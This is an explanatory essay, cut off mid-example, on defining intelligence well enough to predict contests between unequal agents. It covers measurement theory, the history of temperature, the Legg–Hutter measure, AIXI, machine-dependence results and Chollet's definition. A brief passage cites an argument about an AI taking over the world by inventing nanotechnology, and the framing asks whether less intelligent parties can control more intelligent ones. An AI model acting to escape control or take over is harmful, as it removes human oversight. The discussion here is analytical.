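# Defining intelligence well enough to predict what happens between more and less intelligent entities

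## What a principle about greater and lesser intelligence needs from a definition

Intelligence is, roughly, the capacity of a person, animal or machine to learn, reason, solve problems and reach goals. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed dozens of more exact definitions without agreeing on one. The rough meaning is good enough for most purposes, but not for stating a general principle that, under given conditions, a difference in intelligence between two entities makes a particular outcome certain or likely.

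One such principle is that a less intelligent thing does not control a more intelligent one. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton allows a single exception, a mother controlled by her baby. Whether the principle is true depends on what "more intelligent" means. If it means better at chess, the principle is false, because the owner of a chess program can lose every game to it and still close the laptop. If it means scoring higher on an IQ test, any manager who directs a higher-scoring subordinate is a counterexample. If it means better at getting one's way against opposition, the principle cannot be false, but only because it restates the definition.

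### The general form and the four requirements

Written out in full, a general principle looks like this:

*If I(A) > I(B), then in interactions of kind G the outcome favours A with probability at least p.*

A and B are the two entities and I is the measure of intelligence. G is the kind of interaction, such as a game of chess, a negotiation, or an attempt by one party to keep the other locked up. The number p sets the strength of the claim. If p is 1, one counterexample refutes the principle, but if p is 0.9, refuting it takes a series of cases. The everyday version leaves out G and p, so it is hard to tell what would count against it. Hinton's example of a mother and baby refutes the version in which G covers all dealings between any two creatures and p is 1, so a defender has to narrow G or lower p.

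For the "if" part to have any content, the definition behind I must rank any two entities by intelligence or explicitly leave them as not comparable. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) describes homing pigeons that learned within 15 to 30 days to classify breast-cancer slides with up to 95% accuracy, though no pigeon can write code or speak. We can't say whether such a pigeon is more intelligent than a programmer who cannot read a slide until we decide how to weigh one ability against the other.

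A ranking of intelligence should be robust, meaning that it should survive a change to an equally defensible convention. Olympic medal tables often lack this robustness, since one country may lead on gold medals and another on total medals. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, likens an IQ score to a decathlon score because both are weighted sums of separate results. If a modest change in the weights reverses the order of A and B, the principle predicts victory for A under one set of weights and for B under the other, with no reason to prefer either forecast.

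Independence means that an observer can measure intelligence without looking at the outcome it is meant to predict. Wrestlers, for example, weigh in before the bout, so the claim that the heavier wrestler usually wins could turn out to be wrong, which makes it informative.

A measure can pass on all these counts and still be useless for prediction. Anyone with a tape measure can rank chess players by height and get the same order before a game is played, but height does not predict who will win. Prediction also requires a theorem or a regularity that links a difference in the measure to an outcome. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, whose tests for a good definition Chen adopts, called a concept fruitful if it helps to formulate many general laws. He pointed to psychological quantities that researchers had defined by an exact description of tests, then dropped when they did not find the laws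 they had hoped for.

### When "intelligent" explains something

People break independence most easily in informal talk. A player wins, a spectator calls her the more intelligent of the two, and when someone asks how he knows, he points to the win. "The more intelligent player wins" is then true whatever happens on the board, so nobody can use it to predict who will win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) describes the general problem. If a concept means nothing beyond the method used to measure it, the method is valid by convention, and asking whether it measures correctly is pointless. The psychologist Edwin Boring came close to this in 1923 when he proposed that intelligence is what the tests test. His proposal is harmless when the outcome being predicted is something like success in a trade, but circular when the outcome is the test score itself.

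In *The Futility of Intelligence*, the pseudonymous writer XiXiDu argues that the word "intelligence" nearly always adds nothing. One example is the claim that an AI will take over the world by using its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology. Removing "using its superhuman intelligence" leaves the claim that the AI will take over the world by inventing nanotechnology, and nothing seems to be lost. Replacing "intelligence" with "magic" works about as well.

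A reply in the comments under the essay compares "intelligent" with "fast". Saying that a cheetah won a race because it is fast rules out a head start or lazy rivals as the explanation. Saying that General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent likewise rules out luck, larger numbers and better weapons. Neither statement describes muscle fibres or synapses, but an explanation rarely needs that much detail.

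The reply seems right, but it works for the cheetah because anyone can time a cheetah on another day with no rival present. Another participant in the discussion observed that troop numbers are easy to count and weapons can be allowed for, whereas tactical ability is hard to quantify except by setting generals against each other repeatedly. A short record of wins is poor evidence. If a general wins four evenly matched battles in a row, one in sixteen generals of no special skill would have done the same. If he either always wins or wins half the time, and the two are equally probable at first, four wins raise the probability that he always wins to about 94%. If only one general in a hundred always wins, the same four wins raise it to about 14%. An observer therefore needs other evidence, and the defender of "intelligent" suggested skill at chess and war games, grades at West Point, and what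 other generals thought of his tactics. An observer could collect all of this before the next battle.

The two participants also disagreed about whether ability in one field predicts ability in others. The sceptic suspected that being a good general, chess player or investor have little in common. The defender answered that a dog would be bad at all three, and that reading Clausewitz aloud to it would not help. This is a fair point about very large gaps in intelligence, but it does not settle what happens when both parties are competent. The sceptic noted that even among humans, data become sparse at the upper end of the IQ scale.

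### Temperature as a model of success

"Warmer" was once as loose a term as "more intelligent", but it became a measure to which a general principle applies. The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes how in his book *Inventing Temperature*. NYU's lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, quote the astronomer Edmond Halley complaining in 1693 that each workman marked his thermometers by his own standard. Thermometers had improved by 1776, when the Royal Society appointed a committee on thermometry, but the best still differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water, according to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*. Part of the discrepancy arose because water's boiling point changes with atmospheric pressure.

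Improving the bad instruments was a circular problem, because checking a thermometer requires knowing the true temperature, which itself requires a thermometer. According to the NYU notes' summary of Chang, investigators get out of this circle by starting with a standard they know to be imperfect, using it to build a better one, and then using the better one to correct the first. The sense of touch first gave people grounds for trusting thermoscopes, devices that show warmer and colder without numbers. People then used thermoscopes to find errors in the sense of touch, and numbered thermometers came later.

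A problem Fahrenheit faced shows the procedure on a small scale. He wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of a warm fluid and a cool one, but the mixing vessel's own temperature affected the result. To avoid this, the vessel would have to start at the temperature of the mixture, which was what he was trying to find. Chang suggests starting the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two fluids, measuring the mixture, setting the vessel to that reading, and repeating until the remaining error is small enough.

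Theory improved alongside the instruments. Early thermoscopes responded to both temperature and pressure, as Akbay notes in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, and a better understanding of heat helped people separate the two. People became confident that there was one thing to measure because different methods agreed. The essay *on inventing temperature and the realness of properties* argues that when instruments of different design agree, a single cause probably explains the agreement. It also cautions that two distinct properties would produce the same agreement if they happened to move together over the range observed so far.

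The physicist Percy Bridgman created pressures so high that every known gauge failed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concluded that two methods of measurement give two concepts until someone shows otherwise. To count as measuring the same concept, the methods must at least agree wherever both apply. This is hard to show for intelligence, because an IQ test and a pigeon's slide test have almost no subjects in common.

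Temperature has a general principle about unequal bodies, which is that heat flows from the hotter to the colder when two bodies touch and nothing else interferes. It meets all four requirements. Any two ordinary bodies have a ranking, good thermometers of different makes agree on it, an observer can read both temperatures before the bodies touch, and the link is the flow of heat. The condition G is needed because a refrigerator moves heat the other way by drawing power from outside. The choice of quantity matters too. A bath of lukewarm water holds more heat than a cup of boiling water, so someone who ranked bodies by total heat would predict the wrong direction of flow.

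Akbay uses the same history to criticize IQ research. He argues that researchers refined its definitions, tests and theories only against one another. They checked the tests against school grades, though the test tasks were scholastic from the start, and derived their theories from correlations among the test scores. They had no independent check like the one the physics of heat provided for thermometers. Akbay limits this criticism to psychometrics and exempts neighbouring fields. The essay on Chang's book raises a different worry, which applies to any measure of capability in AI systems. If one system is better at programming in Python and another at translating Latin, their order depends on which tasks the assessor cares about, whereas ordering temperatures involves no such choice.

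### How much more intelligent

Applying the principle about heat requires knowing only which body is hotter, but other claims require more information. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces the psychologist S. S. Stevens's classification of measurement scales, the upper three levels of which are relevant here.

| Scale | What the numbers support | Examples from Stevens | A matching claim about intelligence |
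|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Greater or less | Hardness of minerals, raw test scores | A is more intelligent than B |
| Interval | Comparison of differences | Celsius temperature | A is as far above B as B is above C |
| Ratio | Comparison of ratios | Kelvin temperature, length | A is twice as intelligent as B |

The step from interval to ratio is the one people most often take without noticing. The ratio between 90 °F and 45 °F is two, but the same temperatures in Celsius, 32.2° and 7.2°, have a ratio of about four and a half. The encyclopedia entry *Measurement and Measurement Theory* concludes that science has little use for statements whose truth depends on the choice of scale. "Twice as warm" makes sense only on a scale such as Kelvin, where zero is the lowest possible temperature rather than an arbitrary mark. "Twice as intelligent" would need a similar zero, which IQ lacks because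 its scores only show where a person stands relative to other people who took the test.

Even equal differences are hard to establish. One commenter on the essay about Chang's book proposed marking Celsius degrees by mixing freezing and boiling water in fixed proportions, 99 parts to one for the first degree and so on. Others objected that a degree may take more heat at one point on the scale than at another, so the marks might not be evenly spaced. Stevens listed standard scores, which include IQ, among the interval scales, but with a question mark. Chen gives a reason for doubt when a machine is being tested, since a rise from 50 to 55 that looks slight on a scale fitted to humans might be a large improvement for the system.

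The general form above uses only ">", so it needs only an ordinal scale. A principle that applies only when the gap is large, or in which p grows with the gap, needs an interval scale or some other way to define a large gap.

### What the informal definitions share

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some seventy definitions, 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Legg and Hutter found three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an individual that interacts with an environment, it relates to success at some goal, and it depends on how well the individual adapts to different goals and environments. Their own definition combines these features: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Because a single contest is a small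 part of that range, an observer can measure an agent's intelligence mostly from its success elsewhere, without relying on who wins the contest.

The definitions in the collection disagree more than this summary suggests. For the AI researcher Roger Schank, intelligence "means getting better over time", and several of the older psychologists also put learning at the centre of their definitions. This difference can change which of two entities counts as more intelligent. A definition based on achievement ranks a chess master who has stopped improving above a gifted beginner, while one based on learning ranks the beginner higher. Which ranking predicts the winner depends on whether they play tonight or in ten years.

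Recent proposals differ even more. Ng objects that a definition by goals fits poorly when there is no clear goal or reward, as with programs that generate images. He defines intelligence as the ability to produce new examples of a concept from given ones. A system is ε-intelligent at a concept if no judge in a chosen panel can tell its products from the originals by a margin greater than ε. The system does not have to learn, so a language model with frozen parameters still counts as intelligent if its answers are right. The definition ranks systems on one concept at a time, and the ranking depends on the panel. Ng concedes that judges can no longer verify how good a system is once its remaining errors are too fine for them to detect. This is a problem for a principle about very unequal parties if the judges come from the weaker side. Skill at producing examples also does not yet imply anything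 about who prevails in a conflict.

Chen weighs six families of definition against Carnap's tests and settles on the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the prediction. He argues that prediction alone is not enough, because two people may foresee the same rain and only one of them take an umbrella. A weather-forecasting system would also count as intelligent. Requiring benefit fixes this but makes the measure less independent of the outcomes it is used to predict, since benefiting from an encounter is much the same as coming out of it well. Anyone using Chen's measure to predict encounters therefore has to assess benefit in other situations. And if A is better at forecasting but B is better at benefiting from what it foresees, ranking them again requires weights.

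### Agents, environments and programs

Legg and Hutter turned one of these ideas, achieving goals in many environments, into a formula, and the mathematical work on it shares a few terms. An agent is whatever acts. The environment is everything the agent acts on, and it responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. In a video game, the player's actions are button presses, the observation is the picture on the screen, and the reward is the change in the score. If two agents meet, each is part of the other's environment.

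A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action, given everything that has happened so far. It covers every possible history, including those that never occur, so two agents can behave the same way for an afternoon and still have different policies.

The remaining terms describe how simple or complicated something is. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Ten bits single out one possibility among 1,024, and n bits single out one among 2ⁿ. A program's length in bits is the number of zeros and ones in it. A universal machine is a computer that can run any program, given enough time and memory. There are many universal machines, and a task that takes a few bits to specify on one, because its designer built in a command for it, may take thousands on another. Measuring simplicity by program length therefore requires choosing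 a machine, and robustness requires that the ranking of agents not depend on that choice.

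## Scoring an agent by its success across all computable environments

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) scores an agent by adding up the reward it can expect in each environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. The score depends only on what the agent does, so in principle it applies to an ant, a chess program or a person.

### The value of a policy in one environment

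Legg and Hutter give a simple game as an example of an environment. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and, before they settle, the player guesses how many will show heads. A player who guesses right keeps both coins. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is to guess one in every round. If the coins may be biased, a better policy is to count the heads over many rounds and switch to guessing zero or two when the count justifies it.

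Which agent has the higher total reward can depend on when the rewards are added up. Suppose one agent soon finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and earns 1.0 in every round after that. After 100 rounds the first leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads by about 936 to 900. The standard remedy is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate. If each round of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.95, though, an agent has little reason to plan more than 20 rounds ahead, and every other fixed rate also limits how far ahead it is worth planning. Legg and Hutter did not want intelligence to depend on an adjustable number, so they admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. Each environment then determines how much early rewards count relative to late ones. The value of a policy in an environment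 is the total reward it can expect there, which lies between 0 and 1.

An environment must also be computable, meaning that a program can calculate the probability of each observation and reward from what has happened so far. Coin tosses meet this condition because a program can calculate the odds of a toss without predicting the result. Legg and Hutter argue that the physical world probably does too, because no known law of physics involves probabilities that a program could not calculate.

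### Why environments cannot all count equally

Combining an agent's values in all these environments into one score requires deciding how much each environment counts. Equal weights are impossible for infinitely many environments, because even tiny weights would add up to infinity. They are possible for a finite collection, but they can give every agent the same score.

Suppose an agent sees a string of bits one at a time and earns a reward for each next bit it predicts correctly. After 1111, the next bit may be 0 or 1. If both continuations have equal weight, either prediction is right in one case and wrong in the other, and the same is true after any other beginning. Over all 1,024 strings of ten bits, a careful statistician therefore averages five correct predictions, and so does someone who always predicts 0 or who bets against every pattern. The statistician can score higher than they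 do only if strings whose earlier bits help predict later ones have more weight than other strings.

David Wolpert and William Macready proved a general result of this kind in 1997. Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that all methods of searching for the best option perform equally well on average over all possible finite problems, provided that no method tries the same option twice. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) proves a version for agents that receive rewards. Its environments are machines with a finite number of internal states, none of which ever recurs, and all machines with the same number of states count equally. Suppose the only rewards are 0 and 1. For every machine that gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state, another gives 0 there and is otherwise identical. The agent cannot tell the two apart before it acts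 in that state, and the state never recurs, so the gain in one cancels the loss in the other. Every agent therefore scores the average of the possible rewards, here one half. Hibbard points out that the ban on recurring states, though it looks artificial, holds in the physical universe if some irreversible process is always under way somewhere.

We could rank two agents without weighting the environments if one dominated the other, doing at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that this never happens when all computable environments are included. Suppose a rival does better than some policy in one environment. The two must then choose different actions after some history. There is a computable environment that reproduces this history, then gives full reward forever to an agent that takes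 the original policy's action and no reward forever to any other. The rival does worse there, so it does not dominate. A policy is called Pareto optimal if no other dominates it, so every policy is Pareto optimal, including one that does nothing. Ranking agents across all computable environments therefore requires deciding which environments matter more.

### Weighting by simplicity

Legg and Hutter base their weights on Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. IQ tests rely on it too. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8 and then gives 58. Someone who answers 10 has preferred the simpler rule. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight so that agents that reason this way do better on average.

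Their measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object on a chosen universal machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print a zero in a loop. Most irregular strings of that length have high complexity because there are far too few short programs to produce them all. The complexity K of an environment is essentially the length of the shortest program that calculates its probabilities.

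The weight of an environment is 2^(−K), so each additional bit halves it. This is also the probability of hitting on the shortest program by tossing a coin for each of its bits. Legg and Hutter use machines on which no program is the beginning of another, and this keeps the sum of all the weights from exceeding 1. For a policy π, the Legg–Hutter measure Υ (upsilon) is

*Υ(π) = the sum, over all computable environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)*

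where V(π, μ) is the value of π in μ.

A complex environment is not necessarily difficult. It may produce intricate, unpredictable observations and still give the full reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter still weight environments by complexity because Occam's razor concerns how simple a model of the environment is, not how easy it is to earn rewards there.

### From random choice to AIXI

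Legg and Hutter check the formula on a series of simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low because it exploits no regularity. A better one keeps a table of the rewards that have followed each action after each observation, and nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record. This agent fails in an environment that gives a reward only when an action differs from the one before, because its table does not include previous actions. An agent whose table includes them learns to alternate. It still fails on a playground slide, where resting at the bottom gives a small reward. Climbing gives no reward, but sliding down afterwards gives sixteen times as much as resting. An agent that adds up its next two expected rewards learns to climb. Each agent generalises the one before it and scores higher.

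IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores low on this measure. Its value is very high in chess but low in almost every other environment, and chess has little weight because describing its rules takes a fairly long program. Legg and Hutter rank it below the agent with the short table. They leave open how a person would compare with existing learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses.

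AIXI, which Hutter had defined some years earlier, has the highest possible score. It starts with the weights 2^(−K) as its probabilities of being in each environment, and revises them as observations come in. Before each action it considers every possible future in every environment and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. This maximizes its score because the measure is expected reward calculated with the same initial probabilities.

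No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every object. Leike (2016) proves in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that a program cannot converge to AIXI even by repeatedly revising its output, though it can converge to policies that perform within any chosen margin of AIXI.

### Estimating the score

The same obstacle prevents anyone from calculating the Legg–Hutter measure exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimate it by sampling. They generate random programs in BF, an eight-command language, adding symbols until they reach one that ends the program. Short programs turn up more often than long ones, so the sampling gives simpler environments more weight without anyone having to compute their complexity. Each program is an environment, and an agent's estimated score is its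 average reward over the sample. Legg and Veness discard programs that run too long, because no general method can tell which programs will ever stop. They also run each program a second time with the sign of the rewards reversed, so that an agent choosing at random scores zero.

Legg and Veness tested most agents on 10,000 sampled programs. In trials of 100,000 steps, the ranking matched their expectations. From lowest to highest, it was random choice, an agent that only tracks the average reward of each action, three variants of a standard learning method called Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI. In shorter trials MC-AIXI no longer ranked first, because its elaborate model of the world takes longer to learn, but the other agents kept their order. The length of a trial is therefore a convention that can change the ranking.

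Legg and Veness also mention a related test in which people did no better than simple Q-learning in environments of three to nine states. They suspect that those environments had random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people. If so, people only matched such a basic program because of the choice of environments.

### How the choice of machine changes the order

The weights depend on program lengths, which depend on the choice of universal machine. Suppose there are only three environments, and their programs are 1, 2 and 3 bits long on one machine but 3, 2 and 1 bits long on another.

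| Environment | Value for A | Value for B | Weight on the first machine | Weight on the second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

On the first machine, A scores 0.45 + 0.075 + 0.025 = 0.55 and B scores 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1125 = 0.5125, so A is more intelligent. On the second, B leads by 0.70 to 0.2875, although neither agent has changed its behaviour in any environment.

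The well-known invariance theorem is too weak to rule out such reversals. Any universal machine can run another's programs with the help of a compiler, a fixed program that translates between them, so changing machines adds at most the compiler's length to the complexity of any object. A fixed number of extra bits is harmless for many purposes, but here each extra bit halves an environment's weight. If the compilers in the two directions have lengths c and d, the theorem guarantees that A stays ahead of B only when A's score is more than 2^(c+d) times B's. In the example c and d are both 2, so the required factor is 16, but A leads by a factor of only 1.07. Compilers of 100 bits each would require a factor of 2²⁰⁰. No agent can have such a lead if an environment that always gives the full reward takes, say, 20 bits to describe, because every agent would then score at least about a millionth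 and none can score more than 1.

Hibbard shows that the choice of machine can greatly distort the measure. For any environment, such as chess against a particular program, one can build a machine that runs it when given the one-bit program "1" and requires the program for every other environment to begin with at least ten extra zeros. Chess then has a weight of one half, and all the other environments together have less than a thousandth. On this machine, Deep Blue scores far above the simple learner that Legg and Hutter rank ahead of it.

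### Machines on which AIXI scores badly

AIXI also depends on the choice of machine, because its initial probabilities come from program lengths. Leike and Hutter use this to make it follow any computable policy, however poor. They construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. They choose a machine on which this environment has nearly all the weight, and call the resulting initial probabilities the dogmatic prior.

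The dogmatic prior can make AIXI assign a probability of about 99% to the punishing environment. Departing from the policy could then earn at most about 0.0099, even if it brought the full reward of 1 in every other environment. AIXI therefore keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Experience does not correct the mistake, because an agent that never departs from the policy sees the same things whether or not the punishment exists. In a bit-prediction task, this can leave AIXI with a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

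Another of their constructions is an environment in which the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", with full reward forever, or to "hell", with no reward ever. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, every agent that does not choose at random scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, so that first action affects its score more than everything else it can do.

Leike and Hutter draw three corollaries from these constructions. The first keeps the measure fixed and builds AIXI on a different machine, where a dogmatic prior makes it follow a terrible policy and score as close to the minimum as one likes. The second keeps AIXI fixed and changes the measure. If AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other leads to heaven, AIXI scores almost 0 while other agents can score almost 1. The third is that every computable policy, even doing nothing, scores as close to the maximum as one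 likes on some machine. The maximum on that machine may be low, since the threat of punishment prevents any agent from doing much better than one that does nothing, but doing nothing still ranks almost at the top.

Measuring simplicity by program length works much better for pure prediction. Leike and Hutter note that when Solomonoff induction, the predictor on which AIXI builds, predicts a computable string, changing the machine that runs the programs changes the number of errors only by a constant. The predictor sees the next bit regardless of its guess, so a bad starting assumption eventually loses its influence. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a bad starting assumption can keep it from ever trying the actions that would correct that assumption.

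### Attempts to limit the choice of machine

There is limited evidence that choosing a less contrived machine would avoid this problem. Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents, and they found the order of their simple agents fairly insensitive to natural choices. In experiments, Legg and Veness found that their ranking stayed roughly the same when they changed the number of symbols available to BF or the order in which programs wrote observations and rewards. But these were small changes to one machine, and they acknowledge that they tried no other. They also note that a different language would favour different agents. One that handles lists concisely, such as Lisp, would give more weight to environments built from lists, while one like Prolog would favour environments with logical rules.

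This reply requires a definition of a natural machine. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to find one that did not depend on anyone's taste. Müller considered the probability that one machine simulates another, which is higher when the compiler is short. If one moved from machine to machine with these probabilities, the proportion of time spent on each might stabilize, giving more weight to machines that others simulate easily. He found that no such stable distribution exists.

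Another proposal is to start from a reference machine and accept only machines with short compilers to and from it. This excludes some bad machines, such as one from Leike and Hutter that makes all policies equally good for an agent with a limited lifetime by scrambling its actions so that they have no effect on its rewards. The compiler for running ordinary programs on that machine needs one bit for every step of the lifetime, so it is too long when the lifetime is long. The dogmatic prior is harder to exclude. If the threshold below which the agent abandons its policy is 0.01, running ordinary programs on the dogmatic machine takes only seven extra bits. The compiler in the other direction is also short if the policy is simple, such as doing nothing. The proposal also still requires someone to choose the reference machine.

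Legg and Veness suggest that very powerful agents such as AIXI would score well on any machine if they could practise on sample environments before the test. Practice would help an ordinary AIXI in the heaven-and-hell environment, where it could learn that its usual first action is disastrous. Practice would probably help an AIXI with a dogmatic prior less, because it avoids the actions it needs to try.

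More exploration addresses that problem. In 2013 Tor Lattimore defined BayesExp, an agent that sometimes acts purely to learn. In every computable environment, the amount by which it falls short of the best achievable value shrinks to zero on average, whichever machine defines its initial probabilities. Leike proves a similar result for Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks an environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again.

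These results hold for every machine, but they have limitations. BayesExp has to try actions that it can tell are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. The best achievable value is measured from the agent's present position, so an agent can meet the standard by falling into a trap from which nothing better is possible. The guarantee also covers only the long run and sets no deadline, so it can't be used to predict which of two agents will do better in the next thousand steps.

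### Objections to weighting by simplicity

A natural machine would not satisfy critics who object to the weighting itself. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, complains that performance in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determines the score almost completely, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. Hibbard similarly objects that, on any machine, a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of the score. He adds that preferring short programs makes sense when they serve as answers, as in Occam's razor, but that the programs here pose questions, and longer programs pose harder ones.

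Some preference for simplicity is unavoidable. Only finitely many environments have a complexity below any given number, so weights with a finite total must shrink towards zero as complexity grows. Short programs can also be hard to understand. Legg and Veness found many environments of about 30 BF symbols (roughly 100 bits, given an alphabet of about ten symbols) incomprehensible. But neither point requires weights to halve with every bit, or determines how to weigh two environments of moderate complexity against each other.

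Alexander's alternative treats the environments as voters instead of giving them numerical weights. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, regardless of the margin. Simple majority voting would not guarantee a consistent ranking. If one environment ranks three agents A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then a majority favors A over B, B over C, and C over A.

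With infinitely many voters, a device called an ultrafilter solves this. It specifies which groups of environments are large enough to decide the vote, subject to four rules. The empty group never decides, a deciding group still decides if members are added, exactly one of any group and its complement decides, and the overlap of two deciding groups also decides. The last rule makes the ranking consistent. If agent A does better than B throughout one deciding group, and B does better than C throughout another, then A does better than C in every environment the groups share, and those environments are enough to decide. For a given ultrafilter and list of environments, any two deterministic agents are therefore either ranked or tied.

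Alexander proves that, for certain kinds of team, a team with more intelligent members is itself more intelligent. In one kind, the first observation determines which member acts from then on. If each member of one such team ranks above its counterpart in another, the first team ranks above the second.

Nobody can use the method to compare two actual agents. With the simplest ultrafilters, one environment decides every vote, and an agent can match any rival in a single environment by blindly repeating the rival's sequence of actions. Mathematicians have proved that other ultrafilters exist, but also that nobody can give an explicit example of one. Different ultrafilters or lists of environments can also rank the same two agents in opposite orders. Alexander takes this as a sign that there are different types of intelligence, but a general principle would then have to specify which type it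 is about.

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the idea of judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They argue that "simplicity" is vague and that people interpret it very differently. They also know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Machine learning research does offer arguments for simple hypotheses, but those arguments concern the amount of computation required and how well predictions hold up on new data, and they don't assume that the truth is simple.

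Kolmogorov complexity is precisely defined once someone has chosen a machine, which resolves the charge of vagueness. The other criticism is more serious, because the no-free-lunch results show that equal weights are useless but don't justify these particular unequal ones. Dominitz and Manski start instead from decision theory, in which a decision-maker lists the situations that might arise and then discards every option that another option dominates. If the list contains all computable environments, this step discards nothing, because every policy is Pareto optimal. Their approach therefore needs a shorter list, chosen for a particular kind of decision.

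Hibbard, and separately Legg and Veness, suggest ways to adapt the weights to our world. Hibbard would write environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, so that similar actions tend to have similar results, as they often do in physics. Legg and Veness consider a machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in. Either change would make the score more relevant to real encounters, but would also reward agents whose design already suits our world. The Legg–Hutter measure makes no allowance for built-in knowledge, unlike the later definition by the AI researcher François Chollet.

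### The measure against the four requirements

The Legg–Hutter measure ranks agents. Once the reference machine is fixed, every agent has a score, so any two can be compared, including agents as different as Deep Blue and a table of past rewards. Nobody can calculate the scores exactly, but sampling environments can order agents whose scores are far enough apart. To rank people or animals, an experimenter also has to turn the abstract observations and rewards into things the subjects can perceive and care about.

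This measure does not meet the requirement of robustness. All universal machines are equally defensible unless someone can say which are natural, and Leike and Hutter's corollaries show that changing the machine can move an agent from one end of the scale to the other. A defender could limit a principle to pairs of agents that rank in the same order on every machine in some specified family. That condition would be workable, but Legg and Veness's variations on BF are a very small family.

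Whether an agent's score is independent of the contest it is supposed to predict also depends on the machine. If a contest takes 1,000 bits to describe, its weight is 2^(−1,000), and leaving it out would not noticeably change any agent's score. On a machine like Hibbard's, the same contest could have half the total weight, and a high score would then largely reflect success in that contest.

The measure is only weakly linked to outcomes. If an environment is drawn at random with probability proportional to its weight, the agent with the higher score has the higher expected reward by definition. But the higher-scoring agent won't necessarily win when two agents meet. Legg and Hutter rank the simple learner above Deep Blue, though it would lose to Deep Blue at chess. Giving chess a low weight protects independence, but it also means that the score contains almost no information about chess.

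AIXI's optimality also doesn't imply that an agent with a higher Legg–Hutter score will beat one with a lower score. AIXI considers only computable environments, and an environment that contains another AIXI is not computable. Leike constructs a larger class that can include the other agents and studies players who use Thompson sampling. In computable settings with several agents, these players converge towards a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain much by changing policy alone. But an equilibrium can favour either side, and the convergence theorem doesn't show that it favours the agent with the higher Legg–Hutter score. A theorem about winning has to begin with a specific contest, such as the prediction game that Hibbard also studied.

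## Allowing for prior knowledge, experience and computing power

The Legg–Hutter measure depends only on what an agent does, so it gives the same score to an agent that works out its answers and one that reads the same answers off a list. Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 positions, and a lookup table with a good move for each never loses. The table plays better than most children, but a child who knows the game can also try it on a four-by-four board, where the table has no entries. Which is more intelligent depends on whether intelligence means what an entity can do now (its power) or how efficiently it acquires that ability.

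### Chollet's definition

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. Chollet argues that developers can bring a system to any level of skill at a given task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or practice, and that the system may still be useless at everything else.

He separates the learner, which he calls an intelligent system, from the "skill program" it produces. The system practises a task and generates a skill program, which then faces new situations from the same task. For example, a procedure for training neural networks to play games is an intelligent system, and the finished network for one game is a skill program.

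Skill is the score that the skill program earns in the new situations. The scope is the set of tasks under consideration, each with a weight for its importance. The other three quantities refer to the solution, which is the shortest program that reaches a chosen level of skill:

- Priors are the share of the solution's information that the system already has before it practises.
- Experience is the share that it receives from practice.
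- Generalisation difficulty is the share still missing from the shortest program that does best on the practice situations, even with the help of the system's initial knowledge. It is zero if doing well in practice is enough to do well afterwards.

For one task and one course of practice, the formula is

*weight × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)*

Chollet sums this over the possible courses of practice, weighted by their probability, and averages the results over the tasks in the scope.

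Suppose two learners both reach a skill of 0.9 on a task whose solution is 1,000 bits long. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the task has a weight of 1, built-in knowledge and practice never supply the same bits, and the best program for the practice situations captures everything the practice reveals.

| | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in knowledge | 100 bits | 500 bits |
| Information from practice | 300 bits | 100 bits |
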